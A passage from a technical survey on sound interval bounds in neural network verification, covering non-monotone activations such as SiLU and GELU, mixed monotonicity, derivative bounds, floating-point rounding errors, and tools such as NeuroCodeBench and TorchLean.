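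The turning points themselves need sound bounds. The slope of SiLU is zero where

x + 1 + exp(x) = 0.

The left-hand side increases with x. It is negative at −1.279 and positive at −1.278, so the turning point lies between them. At that point exp(x) equals −(x + 1), and substituting this into SiLU gives s(x) = x + 1. The minimum is therefore between −0.279 and −0.278, and −0.279 is a sound lower bound. The rounded value in the table, −0.278, is not a sound lower bound because the true minimum is about −0.2785.

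GELU has no such shortcut, but a curve is nearly flat around a turning point, so a small error in its position hardly matters. Suppose the turning point is within δ of a known point p, and the second derivative is never larger than M in absolute value. Then the minimum is at least

g(p) − Mδ²/2.

For GELU, M = 0.8 is enough. Its slope is negative at −0.752 and positive at −0.750, so p = −0.75 and δ = 0.002 give a lower bound of −0.169973. This bound applies only to exact GELU. Programs that use a tanh approximation need a slightly lower bound, because the approximation's minimum is about −0.17004.

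In *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) replace activations such as GELU with polynomials so that a network can run on encrypted data. To bound the error, they find the turning points of polynomials by computing the eigenvalues of a matrix, and they state in a footnote that they assume these numerical results are correct. If the calculation missed a turning point, the error bound could be too small, which would invalidate the guarantee against overflows.

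### The Jordan decomposition

The other repair, mentioned at the start, is to rewrite the activation as a difference of two functions that never decrease. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, do this in a verifier designed for Ising machines, special hardware that searches for the best setting of many binary variables. They use

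f = f₊ − f₋, where

f₊(x) = f(0) + ∫₀ˣ max(f′(t), 0) dt and f₋(x) = ∫₀ˣ max(−f′(t), 0) dt.

The Jordan decomposition puts all the rises of f into f₊ and all the falls into f₋. It exists for every activation whose slope is bounded on each bounded interval.

Let m ≈ −1.278 be the turning point of SiLU. To the right of m, f₊ equals SiLU and f₋ is 0. To the left of m, f₊ stays at s(m) ≈ −0.278 and f₋(x) equals s(m) − s(x). On [−4, 0] the endpoint rule therefore gives

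f₊ ∈ [−0.278, 0] and f₋ ∈ [−0.207, 0],

and subtracting the intervals gives [−0.278, 0.207]. This is sound, but 74% wider than the exact range, [−0.278, 0]. The dependency problem is the cause: an output of 0.207 would require x = 0 in f₊ and x = −4 in f₋.

Each SiLU neuron becomes two neurons, one for f₊ and one for f₋, and the next weight matrix W becomes [W, −W]. The network still computes exactly the same function, and the sign split applies without changes.

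The width of the decomposed interval is the total distance that the function travels up and down. This is at most twice the exact width if the interval has one turning point inside it, and equals the exact width if it has none, so cutting the interval at the turning point m would remove all the excess. The verifier cuts each neuron's interval into many segments, and Li and colleagues prove that narrow enough segments always give a definite result unless the safety margin is exactly zero. For plain interval propagation, the turning-point rule is better because it is exact and needs no extra neurons.

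### Mixed monotonicity

Meyer's main method checks for monotonicity in a whole piece of the network instead of in each activation. If an output always rises with x₁ and falls with x₂, it is smallest at the lowest x₁ and highest x₂, and largest at the opposite corner. Evaluating the output at those two corners gives its exact range, with no dependency problem.

Most pieces of a network are not perfectly monotone, so the method adds a correction. Take a function f of one variable on [l, u], and suppose that its slope is never below −c, for some c ≥ 0. Then f(x) + cx never decreases, and it follows that

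f(l) − c(u − l) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u) + c(u − l).

With several inputs, the method works as follows:

1. Bound the derivative of the output with respect to each input over the whole box.
2. If the midpoint of a derivative interval is positive, use the input's lower end for the lower bound and its upper end for the upper bound. If the midpoint is negative, swap the ends.
3. Evaluate the piece at the two resulting corners.
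4. For each derivative interval that contains both signs, multiply the width of the input by the distance that the derivative interval extends to the less likely side of zero. Subtract the result from the lower bound and add it to the upper bound.

The method needs sound derivative bounds and a Lipschitz-continuous activation, meaning one whose steepness is bounded. A step function does not qualify, but ReLU does despite its kink, if the derivative bounds include both 0 and 1 when the pre-activation can be zero. To add an activation, a user supplies the function, its derivative, and the points where the derivative is smallest and largest. For SiLU these points are −2.3994 and 2.3994. The derivative of exp(−x²) rises, falls and rises again, so the program has to bound the negative of the derivative instead.

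On a single activation, mixed monotonicity can be very loose. The slope of SiLU on [−4, 0] lies between −0.0998 and 0.5, so the correction is 0.0998 × 4 ≈ 0.399 and the result is [−0.471, 0.399]. The method is more useful on larger pieces. Take the earlier tanh network again, with both inputs in [0, 1]:

y = tanh(x₁ − x₂) − tanh(x₁ + x₂).

The slope of the first tanh lies in [0.420, 1] and that of the second in [0.071, 1]. Interval arithmetic then puts the derivative of y with respect to x₁ in [−0.580, 0.929] and the derivative with respect to x₂ in [−2, −0.491]. The lower corner is (0, 1), where y is −1.523, and the upper corner is (1, 0), where y is 0. Only x₁ needs a correction, of 0.580, which gives

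y ∈ [−2.103, 0.580].

Interval propagation gave [−1.726, 0.762], so the new upper bound is tighter but the lower bound is looser. Meyer's algorithm therefore applies the method to every run of consecutive layers and keeps the tightest bounds, which here are [−1.726, 0.580]. A network with L layers has L(L + 1)/2 such runs.

In fact y never falls as x₁ rises, so exact derivative bounds would have given the exact range of y, [−1.523, 0]. Interval arithmetic can't prove that y is monotone in x₁ because it treats the two slopes as independent.

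### Comparison with five interval tools

Meyer re-implemented the bounding steps of interval propagation, ReluVal, Neurify, VeriNet and CROWN in Matlab and compared the method with each. The main test used 10,000 random networks with up to five layers and up to 30 neurons per hidden layer, where each input could vary by ±0.1. The table gives the percentage of networks on which mixed monotonicity gave tighter, equal or looser bounds. ELU is a monotone activation that equals x for positive inputs and exp(x) − 1 for negative ones.

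| Compared with | ReLU | tanh | ELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 73 / 27 / 0 | 71 / 29 / 0 | 79 / 21 / 0 | 79 / 21 / 0 |
| ReluVal | 36 / 32 / 32 | – | – | – |
| Neurify | 16 / 30 / 54 | – | – | – |
| VeriNet | 12 / 31 / 57 | 11 / 21 / 68 | 19 / 21 / 60 | – |
| CROWN | 12 / 31 / 57 | 10 / 21 / 69 | 17 / 21 / 62 | – |

For tanh, CROWN and VeriNet gave tighter bounds on about two thirds of the networks. For SiLU, the only other method compared was interval propagation, which Meyer had extended with the turning-point rule. Newer tools that bound GELU above and below with straight lines would probably be harder to outperform.

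With a monotone activation, mixed monotonicity is never looser than interval propagation, because applying it to one layer at a time gives the same bounds. With SiLU it can be looser, as the single activation above shows, although it never is in the table. As with straight lines, keeping the tighter of the two results ensures that the bounds are never looser than those from interval propagation.

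Results on larger networks are harder to interpret. On 1,000 random networks with five to ten layers, mixed monotonicity was looser than CROWN and VeriNet on 99.9% of the ReLU networks, but tied with them on nearly all the tanh networks. Saturation probably explains the ties, since every method's bounds become [−1, 1] if the intervals are wide enough. On a sigmoid network trained on MNIST, Meyer's re-implementations of CROWN and VeriNet failed on all 250 images because an exponential overflowed, and these failures counted as wins for mixed monotonicity. They failed even when the permitted change per pixel was a thousand times smaller, so the re-implementations may be at fault.

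Mixed monotonicity is also slow. On the large tanh networks it took 29 milliseconds per neuron, compared with 4.8 for CROWN and 0.018 for interval propagation. Its main advantage is that supporting a new activation takes very little code, whereas VeriNet uses several hundred lines of code to find its best linear bounds for S-shaped functions.

### The slopes of tanh and sigmoid

The slope of tanh, 1 − tanh²(x), peaks at x = 0. On [−1, 1] it is 0.420 at both ends, so the endpoint rule would return only the value 0.420, although the true range is [0.420, 1].

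The slope of ReLU, by contrast, is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive inputs. It never decreases, so the endpoint rule works for it everywhere except at the kink. Code that correctly bounds the gradients of ReLU networks can therefore become unsound when someone switches the activation to tanh.

For the slope of tanh, the turning-point rule sets the lower bound to the smaller of the slope's values at the two ends of the interval. The upper bound is 1 if the interval contains 0, and the larger of the two end values otherwise. The same rule holds for the sigmoid, with a peak of 1/4 instead of 1.

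A wrong slope can also make the bounds on the output unsound. In the example above, suppose a program takes the slope of the first tanh to be exactly 0.420. It then computes [−0.580, 0.349] as the range of the derivative with respect to x₁. The midpoint is now negative, so the program picks the wrong corners, (1, 1) and (0, 0), and returns [−1.313, 0.349] as the range of y, which excludes the true minimum of −1.523.

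### Second derivatives

The second derivative of the sigmoid is

σ″(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x))(1 − 2σ(x)).

It is close to 0 far to the left, rises to its maximum, falls through 0 at x = 0 to its minimum, and then rises back towards 0. Setting the third derivative to zero gives 6σ² − 6σ + 1 = 0, so σ = (3 ± √3)/6. The turning points are therefore

x = ±ln(2 + √3) ≈ ±1.317,

and the values there are ±√3/18 ≈ ±0.0962, with the maximum on the left. The upper bound on σ″ is √3/18 if the interval contains −1.317, and the larger end value otherwise. The lower bound is −√3/18 if the interval contains 1.317, and the smaller end value otherwise.

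| Input interval | σ″ at the two ends | True range of σ″ |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0.091 and −0.091 | [−0.091, 0.091] |
| [−3, 0] | 0.041 and 0 | [0, 0.096] |
| [−3, 3] | 0.041 and −0.041 | [−0.096, 0.096] |

For tanh, the turning points are half as far from zero, at ±0.658, and the extreme values are eight times as large, ±0.770.

Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, carry such bounds through whole networks. If a neuron has pre-activation z(x) and output y(x) = f(z(x)), the chain rule gives

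y′ = f′(z) z′ and y″ = f″(z)(z′)² + f′(z) z″.

For y′, they bound f′ over the range of z and then apply the four-corner rule to the product, since both factors are intervals. The formula for y″ contains a square, which is not monotone either, so squaring only the endpoints of the interval can give an unsound bound. If z′ lies in [−1, 2], its square lies in [0, 4], but squaring the endpoints gives [1, 4].

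### Control barrier functions

Engineers use a control barrier function B to prove that a machine, such as a drone or a robot, can stay in a safe region. B must be negative at every unsafe state. Wherever B is zero or positive, some permitted control must also satisfy

(rate of change of B) + αB ≥ 0, with α > 0.

B may then fall, but only more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so the machine never has to leave the region. If B is a neural network, its rate of change is its gradient multiplied by the machine's velocity, so a proof needs sound bounds on that gradient.

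Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, bound the derivative of each tanh between two straight lines and multiply the layers' derivatives together using the linear inequalities described earlier for interval weights. The resulting bounds are tighter than those of Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2023), whose method passes plain intervals backwards through the network. Where the bounds are too loose to decide, the program splits the region in two and tries again.

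The program certified all six test networks. It took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds on two, while dReal, an established solver for nonlinear formulas, took 635 and 1,820 seconds. dReal ran out of time on two others and was not applicable to the last two. The hardest network required 36 minutes and three million regions. Vertovec and colleagues used tanh throughout because it consistently gave the largest safe regions.

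However, one printed formula is wrong. For intervals that cross zero, the paper uses the tangent at the left end as the linear lower bound for tanh itself. On [−0.1, 3], that line reaches 2.97 at z = 3, although tanh is always below 1. The proofs can be trusted only if the program does not use this formula.

### Data poisoning

An attacker who can change some of the training data can influence the gradients and, through them, the trained weights. Interval bounds on the gradients can limit this influence, and Sosnin and colleagues worked on certified training of this kind in 2024. Suppose a weight w lies in [a, b], its gradient g lies in [g_L, g_U] for every permitted change to the data, and the learning rate is η. After one training step, the weight w − ηg lies in

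[a − ηg_U, b − ηg_L].

From the second step on, the weights are intervals too, so the next gradient bounds need both the turning-point rule and the four-corner rule.

The dependency problem is severe here because the gradient depends on the weight that it updates. For the loss w²/2, the gradient is w. With a learning rate of 0.1 and w in [−1, 1], one step shrinks the true interval to [−0.9, 0.9], but interval arithmetic widens it to [−1.1, 1.1]. After 50 steps, the true interval is about ±0.005 and the computed one is about ±117. Plain intervals are therefore best suited to short training runs.

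### Networks that solve differential equations

A physics-informed neural network approximates the solution of a differential equation at a given position and time. Substituting the network into the equation leaves a residual, which would be zero for an exact solution. The residual contains derivatives of the network, often second derivatives, so bounding it over the whole domain requires the rules above. ∂-CROWN (2024) extends CROWN to these derivatives and certifies bounds on the residual and on the errors in the initial and boundary conditions.

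Hsiang and colleagues solve a similar problem for neural operators, which take a function as input and return another function as the solution. Their residual tests use tanh because ReLU has no second derivative at 0. With the input function fixed, only the position varies, so they can cut the domain into very small cells. For the one-dimensional Poisson equation, −u″ = a, they used 2²⁵ (about 34 million) cells and proved in 29 seconds that the residual never exceeds 0.1105. This bound is at most 0.00001 above the largest residual.

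A small residual does not always mean a small error in the solution. For the Poisson equation on [0, 1], the error is at most the boundary error plus one eighth of the largest residual. This gives an error bound of 0.0162, about five times the measured error of 0.0031. For the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves, the error bound is 18, while the measured error is 0.0007. The residual bound was tight here too, but the conversion to a solution error bound has to account for resonance, which can greatly amplify small errors.

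Bounds on first derivatives also cover the gaps between grid points. If a function is at most 5 at one point and its slope is never steeper than 2, it is at most 5.2 within 0.1 of that point. Hsiang and colleagues used this idea on a weather model with 572.5 million parameters. For one forecast, they proved that the predicted temperature is at most 47.240 °C everywhere in a rectangle around California. The highest value they found by sampling was 47.194 °C. The calculation took 3.6 hours on one graphics processor.

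These intervals are tight because the input to the network is fixed. When the input function may vary, the looseness grows exponentially with depth. Hsiang and colleagues did not attempt to certify the eight-layer weather model against such changes. Their bounds also do not account for rounding errors.

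## Rounding errors and machine-checked bounds, 2020 to 2026

The proofs so far treat a network as a function of real numbers. Computers run both networks and verifiers in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds almost every result. Calling a bound "sound" can therefore mean three things:

- The bounds contain every output of the real-number network, provided that the verifier calculates exactly. The derivations in the earlier sections prove this.
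- The bounds contain every output of the real-number network even though the verifier itself rounds.
- The bounds contain every output that the deployed program can return.

*No Soundness in the Real World* distinguishes two kinds of soundness, neither of which implies the other. Bounds have "theoretical soundness" if they contain the real-number outputs despite the verifier's rounding, and "practical soundness" if they contain the program's outputs.

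### Rounding and the order of additions

A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for its sign, 8 for its exponent and 23 for its leading digits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring numbers are 2^−23 apart, or about 0.00000012, and the gap doubles at every power of two. By default, the computer rounds each result to the nearest such number and breaks ties by choosing the one whose last bit is 0. The relative error of one addition, multiplication or division is then at most u = 2^−24, about 0.00000006, unless the result is extremely large or small.

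Just above ω = 2^24 = 16,777,216, consecutive 32-bit floating-point numbers are 2 apart. The number ω + 1 lies halfway between ω and ω + 2 and rounds to ω. So (ω + 1) − ω gives 0, while (ω − ω) + 1 gives 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, both orders give 1.

A network's description does not specify the order in which a neuron adds its terms. Fast libraries split long sums into pieces and merge the partial results, and how they do this can vary with the hardware, the library and the number of inputs processed together.

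The sum 1 + 1 + ω − ω shows why the order of addition matters for bounds. Here ω is a floating-point number large enough that ω + 1 rounds to ω, although ω + 2 is exact. A verifier that adds from left to right gets 2, then ω + 2, then 2. Every step is exact, so even careful rounding gives the interval [2, 2]. A program that starts with ω still has ω after adding each 1, and gets 0 after subtracting ω. The interval is sound for the real-number sum but not for the program, because it excludes 0.

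An interval can also contain the program's output but not the true sum. If a program computes ω + 1 and rounds the result to ω, a verifier that rounds the same way returns the interval [ω, ω], which excludes ω + 1.

### Verified networks that fail when run

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can invalidate proofs about realistic networks. They trained robust image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on a commercial optimiser. They adjusted the brightness of images to find cases where the proof of robustness only just succeeded. Rounding in the actual program was then enough to change the predicted class within the permitted box, although the verifier had ruled this out. The five convolution implementations they tested had different rounding errors,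 so each needed its own counterexamples.

Those failures occur at the limit of what the verifier can prove, so requiring a small safety margin would probably prevent most of them. A margin helps less if an attacker can choose the weights. Jia and Rinard found it easier to induce wrong results in that setting and demonstrated such an attack on CROWN.

*No Soundness in the Real World* deliberately builds networks whose behaviour depends on rounding. It adds neurons to an MNIST classifier that can change the predicted class. The sums in these neurons, like the ones above, come out differently in different precisions or orders. The same network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in some settings and 0.11% in others. One version, run with PyTorch, had an accuracy of 0.11% when a graphics processor handled images one at a time and 98.11% when it handled ten at a time.

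The study tested ten verifier configurations, including versions of β-CROWN, DeepZ and DeepPoly. None detected the hidden behaviour that a change of precision triggers. Of three networks sensitive to the order of additions, all ten detected the easiest, four detected the next, and none detected the hardest. None of the study's eight deployment settings triggered the hardest one either, but a verifier claimed to cover every order would have to detect it.

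This threat mainly concerns networks from an untrusted source, because a developer who trains a network in the usual way is unlikely to produce such neurons by accident.

### Softsign in 32-bit arithmetic

Smooth activations add another problem, because rounding can destroy the monotonicity that the endpoint rule needs. ReLU is safe, since it returns either 0 or its input. Softsign,

f(x) = x / (1 + |x|),

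is a cheap S-shaped activation. It is odd and increasing over the real numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.93749994 at the slightly larger x = 15.00000286, a counterexample that Manino and colleagues give.

Rounding in the denominator causes the drop. At the larger input, 1 + x is 16.00000286. Representable numbers are twice as far apart just above 16 as just below it, and this value lies exactly halfway between two of them, so it rounds up to 16.00000381. The larger denominator puts the computed quotient one step below 0.9375 instead of slightly above it.

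On the interval [14, 15.00000286], the endpoint rule gives an upper bound of 0.93749994, but the program returns 0.9375 at x = 15. The bound is therefore unsound, though only by 0.00000006. On [15, 15.00000286], the lower bound exceeds the upper bound.

The failure is possible because x appears twice in the formula. If a ≤ b, then round(a) ≤ round(b), so a chain of monotone steps that uses x only once stays monotone after rounding. The sigmoid computed as 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is such a chain if the library's exponential is monotone.

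The formula tanh(x) = (exp(2x) − 1)/(exp(2x) + 1) uses the exponential twice and can fail in the same way as softsign. If the computed exponential is 31, the formula gives 30/32 = 0.9375, but if it is slightly larger, at 31.00000572, the formula gives a smaller result, 0.93749994. The equivalent formula 1 − 2/(exp(2x) + 1) uses the exponential once and stays monotone, though it is less accurate near zero.

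### NeuroCodeBench 2.0

The softsign counterexample is part of NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 small C programs for testing software verifiers. Each program comes with a property and a verdict on whether the property holds. Unlike most neural network verifiers, software verifiers analyse program code, including its rounding.

Fifty-seven of the programs test properties of ten activations. The properties include linear bounds, monotonicity, symmetry, limits on the slope between nearby points, and whether applying the inverse function recovers the input. Manino and colleagues checked them against every 32-bit input and found that 44 hold and 13 fail. Tanh and sigmoid have eight tests each. At least two of the tanh properties hold, and at least one of the sigmoid properties fails.

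These verdicts assume that library functions such as tanh are correctly rounded, meaning that they return the floating-point number closest to the exact value. A correctly rounded tanh is monotone, because the exact function is monotone and rounding preserves order. But the C99 standard leaves the accuracy of these functions to each implementation, so some verdicts could change with a less accurate library.

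Another 80 programs test small recurrent networks with tanh or softsign. Manino and colleagues obtained the verdicts by evaluating each network at the lowest and highest permitted inputs and relying on monotonicity for everything in between. Their own softsign example shows that this argument is not exact in 32-bit arithmetic, so a verdict could be wrong if the tested limit equals the network's output at one of those extreme inputs.

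Eight software verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time per program. The table counts their correct and wrong verdicts. In the remaining cases, the verifier gave no verdict.

| Tool | 57 activation tests: correct / wrong | All 912 tests: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 23 / 33 | 371 / 121 |
| ESBMC | 27 / 0 | 162 / 0 |
| Pinaka | 19 / 36 | 115 / 82 |
| PeSCo | 11 / 0 | 49 / 10 |
| CPAChecker | 10 / 0 | 37 / 0 |
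| UAutomizer | 8 / 4 | 36 / 12 |
| 2LS | 12 / 0 | 14 / 0 |
| DIVINE | 4 / 0 | 9 / 0 |

Of the 225 wrong verdicts, 215 were false alarms, where a tool reported a violation that does not exist. The other ten were false proofs, all from PeSCo and all about ReLU networks. None of the tools "proved" a false property of an activation.

CBMC raised false alarms largely because it treated calls to mathematical functions as if they could return almost any value. Adding the source code of MUSL, a C library, reduced CBMC's wrong verdicts from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5, but it increased PeSCo's false proofs from 10 to 27.

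The tools could not solve most of the tests on whole networks. ESBMC solved 6 of 96 tests on networks that approximate a polynomial, and no tool solved any of the 35 tests on networks that estimate probability densities. Computing interval bounds and adding an allowance for rounding is currently more realistic for networks of practical size.

### Rounding the bounds outward

Outward rounding protects interval bounds from the verifier's own rounding errors. The IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic lets a program round the basic operations and square roots up or down on request. For a layer with fixed weights, the procedure is:

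1. Use the sign split to choose the end of each input interval.
2. For the lower bound, round every product and every sum down.
3. For the upper bound, round every product and every sum up.

Evaluating ω + 1 + 1 − ω from left to right gives the intervals [ω, ω + 2], [ω, ω + 4] and finally [0, 4], which contains the exact sum, 2. On hardware that cannot easily switch its rounding direction, a program can round to the nearest number and then move each bound outward to the next representable number after every operation.

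Bounding the output of a particular program is a separate task. If the program's precision and order of operations are known, the verifier can compute each bound with the same operations and rounding. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the program's result always lies between the computed bounds.

The order of operations has to match the program's exactly, however. The matrix form of the sign split, W⁺l + W⁻u + b, does not match because it adds the terms with positive and negative weights separately, and the midpoint-radius form does not match because it is a different calculation. Both are still sound for the real-number network when rounded outward.

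*No Soundness in the Real World* proves that when the order of addition is unknown, outward rounding in one order can miss outputs of another. Adding the terms from largest to smallest, by value or by absolute value, does not always give the smallest result, so neither order is always the worst case. According to the paper, finding the worst order is probably NP-hard.

A verifier does not need to find it, because a standard error bound covers every order at once. In a sum of n numbers, each number takes part in at most n − 1 additions, and each addition multiplies its contribution by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u. The computed sum therefore differs from the exact one by at most

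((1 + u)^(n−1) − 1) · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|).

For 1, 1, ω and −ω, this allowance is about 6. Widening [2, 2] by that amount gives roughly [−4, 8], which includes the troublesome 0. For a neuron with 400 inputs and a bias, allowing for one extra rounding per product, the sum of the terms' absolute values is multiplied by about 0.000024. If that sum is 10, the allowance is 0.00024, which is small compared with the widths of most intervals in this subject. If the program did the whole calculation in 16-bit numbers with u = 2^−11, the allowance would be about 2 and could easily make a proof fail.

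This bound assumes a fixed precision, no overflow and an ordinary sum of products. It does not directly cover Winograd convolution, which rearranges the calculation to use fewer multiplications and has larger rounding errors. Jia and Rinard note that some certification tools already track the rounding errors of ordinary sums. They expect the same approach could extend to Winograd convolution, though how well it would work remained to be studied.

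### Error bounds and enclosures for exp and tanh

Rounding up or down on request works for arithmetic but usually not for exp or tanh, which come from a software library. Let F be the library's version of a monotone function f, and suppose that F(x) is never more than η away from f(x). Then, for every x in [l, u],

F(l) − η ≤ f(x) ≤ F(u) + η,

F(l) − 2η ≤ F(x) ≤ F(u) + 2η.

Widening the bounds by η is enough to contain the real function. Containing the program's own outputs requires 2η, because F(x) may be too high by η while F(u) is too low by η. The verifier must also round outward when it adds or subtracts these amounts.

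For softsign, the two roundings give η ≈ 0.00000012. On [14, 15.00000286], the upper bound rises from 0.93749994 to about 0.93750018, so it now includes 0.9375, which it previously excluded.

The error bound η must be proven. MUSL's documentation says most functions "should have small ulp error", where an ulp is the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers. This is a reasonable target for a library, but it doesn't guarantee a bound that a proof could use.

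With a correctly rounded library, the endpoint rule contains every output of the program's tanh without any widening. Moving each bound outward to the next floating-point number is enough to contain the exact tanh as well. CORE-MATH offers correctly rounded 32-bit versions of exp and tanh, based on formally verified algorithms. It does not fix softsign, because rounding each step correctly does not make the whole formula correctly rounded. The guarantee applies only if the deployed program uses a correctly rounded library.

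Correct rounding is difficult because an exact value can be very close to the midpoint between two floating-point numbers. The library may then need many extra digits to decide which way to round, a problem known as the table-maker's dilemma.

A rigorous enclosure avoids that decision by returning an interval that provably contains the exact value. For tanh(0.25), one can compute such an interval by hand:

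1. Add the first five terms of the series exp(x) = 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24 + … at x = 0.5. This gives 1.6484375.
2. Bound everything left out. The next term is 0.0002604, and each later term is at most a twelfth of the one before, so together they are positive and at most 0.0002841. Hence exp(0.5) lies in [1.648437, 1.648722].
3. Insert this interval into tanh(0.25) = 1 − 2/(exp(0.5) + 1), rounding outward. The result is [0.244837, 0.244919].

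The true value is about 0.2449187. Including more terms narrows the interval. For larger inputs, a program can first halve x several times and then square the result the same number of times. The Arb library does such calculations at any chosen precision. To bound tanh on [l, u], a verifier takes the lower end of the enclosure of tanh(l) and the upper end of the enclosure of tanh(u).

Jia and Rinard also suggest avoiding floating-point rounding errors by using quantised networks that calculate with integers. Integer addition is exact, so its order does not matter unless a sum overflows. An 8-bit tanh is a table with 256 entries, and a program can check directly that the entries never decrease.

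### What PyRAT, DeepZ and DeepPoly promise

PyRAT's developers describe its bounds as always sound. That wording alone does not distinguish between the real-number network and the deployed program.

DeepZ and DeepPoly come with a more specific claim, that they are sound under floating-point arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* accepts that such methods correctly bound the real-number network despite their own rounding, but shows that these bounds do not hold for every deployment. Both tools missed the behaviour that depends on precision and the hardest case that depends on the order of additions. They found the intermediate case, which most of the other tools missed. The study attributes this to wider intervals or a lucky order of additions, not to any guarantee.

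A claim of floating-point soundness is informative only if it specifies which program's rounding errors it covers. If it covers a deployed program, it should also specify the precision, the permitted orders of addition and the mathematical library.

### TorchLean

A programming error in the verifier can still make any of these methods fail. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Lean, a programming language in which a small core program, the kernel, checks mathematical proofs. TorchLean represents a network as a graph of operations, each with an exact definition in Lean. It uses the same graph to run the network, differentiate it and bound its outputs, which reduces the risk of verifying a slightly different network from the intended one.

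Its interval soundness theorem has three conditions:

- every operation comes after the operations whose results it uses;
- all operations belong to a supported set;
- every input lies in its box.

The theorem guarantees that whenever the program computes both a value and a box for an operation, the value lies in the box. The proof applies the earlier induction over layers to the operations in the graph. One version of the theorem covers boxes from any source, provided they are consistent with the interval rule at every operation. The other covers TorchLean's interval procedure.

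TorchLean applies the sign split to linear layers and the endpoint rule to monotone activations such as ReLU and exp. Tanh and sigmoid are also monotone. The endpoint rule does not cover GELU and SiLU, which are not monotone. For tighter bounds, TorchLean has its own version of CROWN, which uses constant bounds from interval propagation where it has no special rule. For operations without a proved rule, TorchLean generally either uses a conservative substitute or excludes them from its strongest theorems.

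George and colleagues separately proved the derivative rules for tanh, sigmoid, SiLU and the tanh approximation of GELU at every input. They proved the rule for ReLU only away from its kink at 0, so the smooth activations are the easier case for derivatives.

TorchLean also contains a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic. For addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square roots, minimum and maximum, Lean has checked that the model returns the exact result, correctly rounded, as long as nothing overflows or becomes undefined. Using this model, George and colleagues proved that interval operations with outward rounding are sound. But the interval evaluator they proved sound for whole networks in 32-bit arithmetic covers only a small class of ReLU networks. For rigorous bounds on tanh and exp, TorchLean calls Arb and uses the result without checking it in Lean. TorchLean therefore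 does not yet have an end-to-end machine-checked proof for tanh networks in 32-bit arithmetic.

On 30 robustness questions about MNIST networks, TorchLean's interval propagation proved none and its version of CROWN proved 6, while an external α-CROWN program produced bounds that would settle 13. George and colleagues describe the results from TorchLean's own methods as verified in Lean, but for speed they used Lean's built-in 64-bit numbers, whose arithmetic the kernel cannot inspect. One stage of training a neural controller took about 1,212 seconds with the bit-by-bit model, compared with 0.015 seconds in PyTorch.

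Anyone who relies on a TorchLean result may also have to trust:

- the Python program that converts a network and its property into TorchLean's format;
- Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, if the calculation used them;
- Arb's enclosures of functions such as tanh;
- the agreement between the 32-bit model and the actual hardware, which may fuse a multiplication and an addition into one rounding, replace very small numbers by zero or change the order of a sum.

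George and colleagues state these assumptions, and the proofs still do not cover code for graphics processors. Stating the assumptions is better than only claiming that a verifier's bounds are sound, because users can check each assumption against the system they use.

### Exact interval bounds on floating-point networks

In theory, floating-point networks can have better interval bounds than real-number networks. The interval approximation theorem for real numbers allows an error δ, and *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) removed that error for floating-point networks. For any target function, there is a floating-point network whose interval bounds on every box within [−1, 1] in each coordinate equal the smallest and largest values of the function in that box, after rounding to floating-point numbers.

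The theorem covers common activations, including ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. It also covers networks that only add and multiply. Over the real numbers, such a network could compute only affine functions, but rounding makes each operation slightly nonlinear, and the construction can use this nonlinearity.

The impossibility result for three points does not carry over to floating-point arithmetic, because its proof requires the output to pass through 0 when it goes from negative to positive. A floating-point function can jump from −1 to +1 between neighbouring inputs, since no floating-point number lies between those inputs.

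This result shows what is possible but does not provide a training method. A network whose accuracy depends on rounding could also behave differently in another precision or with another order of additions, like the manipulated MNIST classifiers. George and colleagues include the exact-bounds property in TorchLean as a formal specification, but do not claim that arbitrary networks satisfy it.

### Tests that expose faulty verifiers

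Most verifiers have no machine-checked proof, so testing remains important. The planted counterexamples in SoundnessBench exposed the pooling bug that affected α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. Such tests are good at catching wrong formulas and assumptions, but they would probably miss a rounding error as small as the one in softsign unless a planted counterexample lay almost exactly on the limit.

NeuroCodeBench has had a similar effect on software verifiers. Manino and colleagues, who all work on the verifier ESBMC, ran its 2023 version on the current benchmark and got 295 wrong verdicts, including 210 false proofs. They traced a sharp rise in false proofs to a faulty implementation of k-induction, a technique for proving properties of loops. Nobody had noticed the fault until the first version of the benchmark appeared. The 2024 version of ESBMC gave no wrong verdicts. The 2025 version solved more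 problems but gave ten false proofs. The 2026 version gave no false proofs, but its correct verdicts fell from 231 to 114.
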